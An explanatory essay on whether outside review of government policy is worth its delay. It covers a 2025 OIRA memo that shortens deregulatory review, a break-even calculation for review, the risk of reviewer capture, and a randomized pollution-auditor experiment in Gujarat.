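Outside checks take time, and the delay hurts people who would benefit from the policy. Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting head, made this complaint in an October 2025 memo about "ossification", the tendency of procedures to slow regulation down, and told agencies to speed up deregulation. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda* reports that the memo limits OIRA's review to 28 days for deregulatory actions and 14 days for rules that are unlawful on their face. The memo also waives some of the usual analysis and encourages agencies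 to skip public comment when they repeal rules they consider unlawful, according to The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025).

Whether a delay is worth its cost can be estimated. Suppose a reform would give 6,000 households an extra £20 a month, and an outside review would hold it up for three months. The households lose £360,000. If the review catches 80% of serious faults and a serious fault would cost £5 million to put right, the review pays for itself when

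chance of a serious fault > 360,000 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000,000) = 9%

A first reform drafted with an unfamiliar AI system might well exceed 9%, but a small change to a form would not, so sending every draft through the same review would waste time.

This reasoning supports shorter reviews for low-risk work, but the memo bases the length of review on whether a policy adds or repeals rules. Repealing a safety rule can do as much harm as writing a bad one. In The Regulatory Review, Daniel Farber of the University of California at Berkeley argued against special treatment for repeals, and Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers University objected that the administration was weakening cost-benefit analysis. Skipping steps can also lose more time than it saves if a court later overturns the repeal.

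A reviewer who sees the design of an analysis early can prevent mistakes that would take months to undo, and the same memo offers agencies "early and substantive discussions" with OIRA. But a reviewer who helps shape the design will be slower to find fault with it later. The ministry could ask one outside expert to comment on the design and another to check the result.

Capture is the danger that a checker comes to serve the interests of those it checks, or of whoever controls it. E&E News reports that the memo calls for OIRA to be the agencies' partner in "the deregulation agenda", which is an awkward position for a reviewer of deregulation. The executive order that extended OIRA's reach, as quoted in the White House guidance, defends presidential control on the grounds that it makes officials more accountable to the American people. That is a fair argument for letting an elected president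 set the objectives, but presidential control does not make the president's staff impartial about whether the supporting evidence is sound.

Private checkers have a different incentive to be lenient, because clients can take their business elsewhere. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, about half of 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment cannot show which mattered most. A legislature could try the same combination for AI-generated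 recommendations by paying for outside checks from its own budget, assigning checkers at random and having a second checker repeat a few of the tests.
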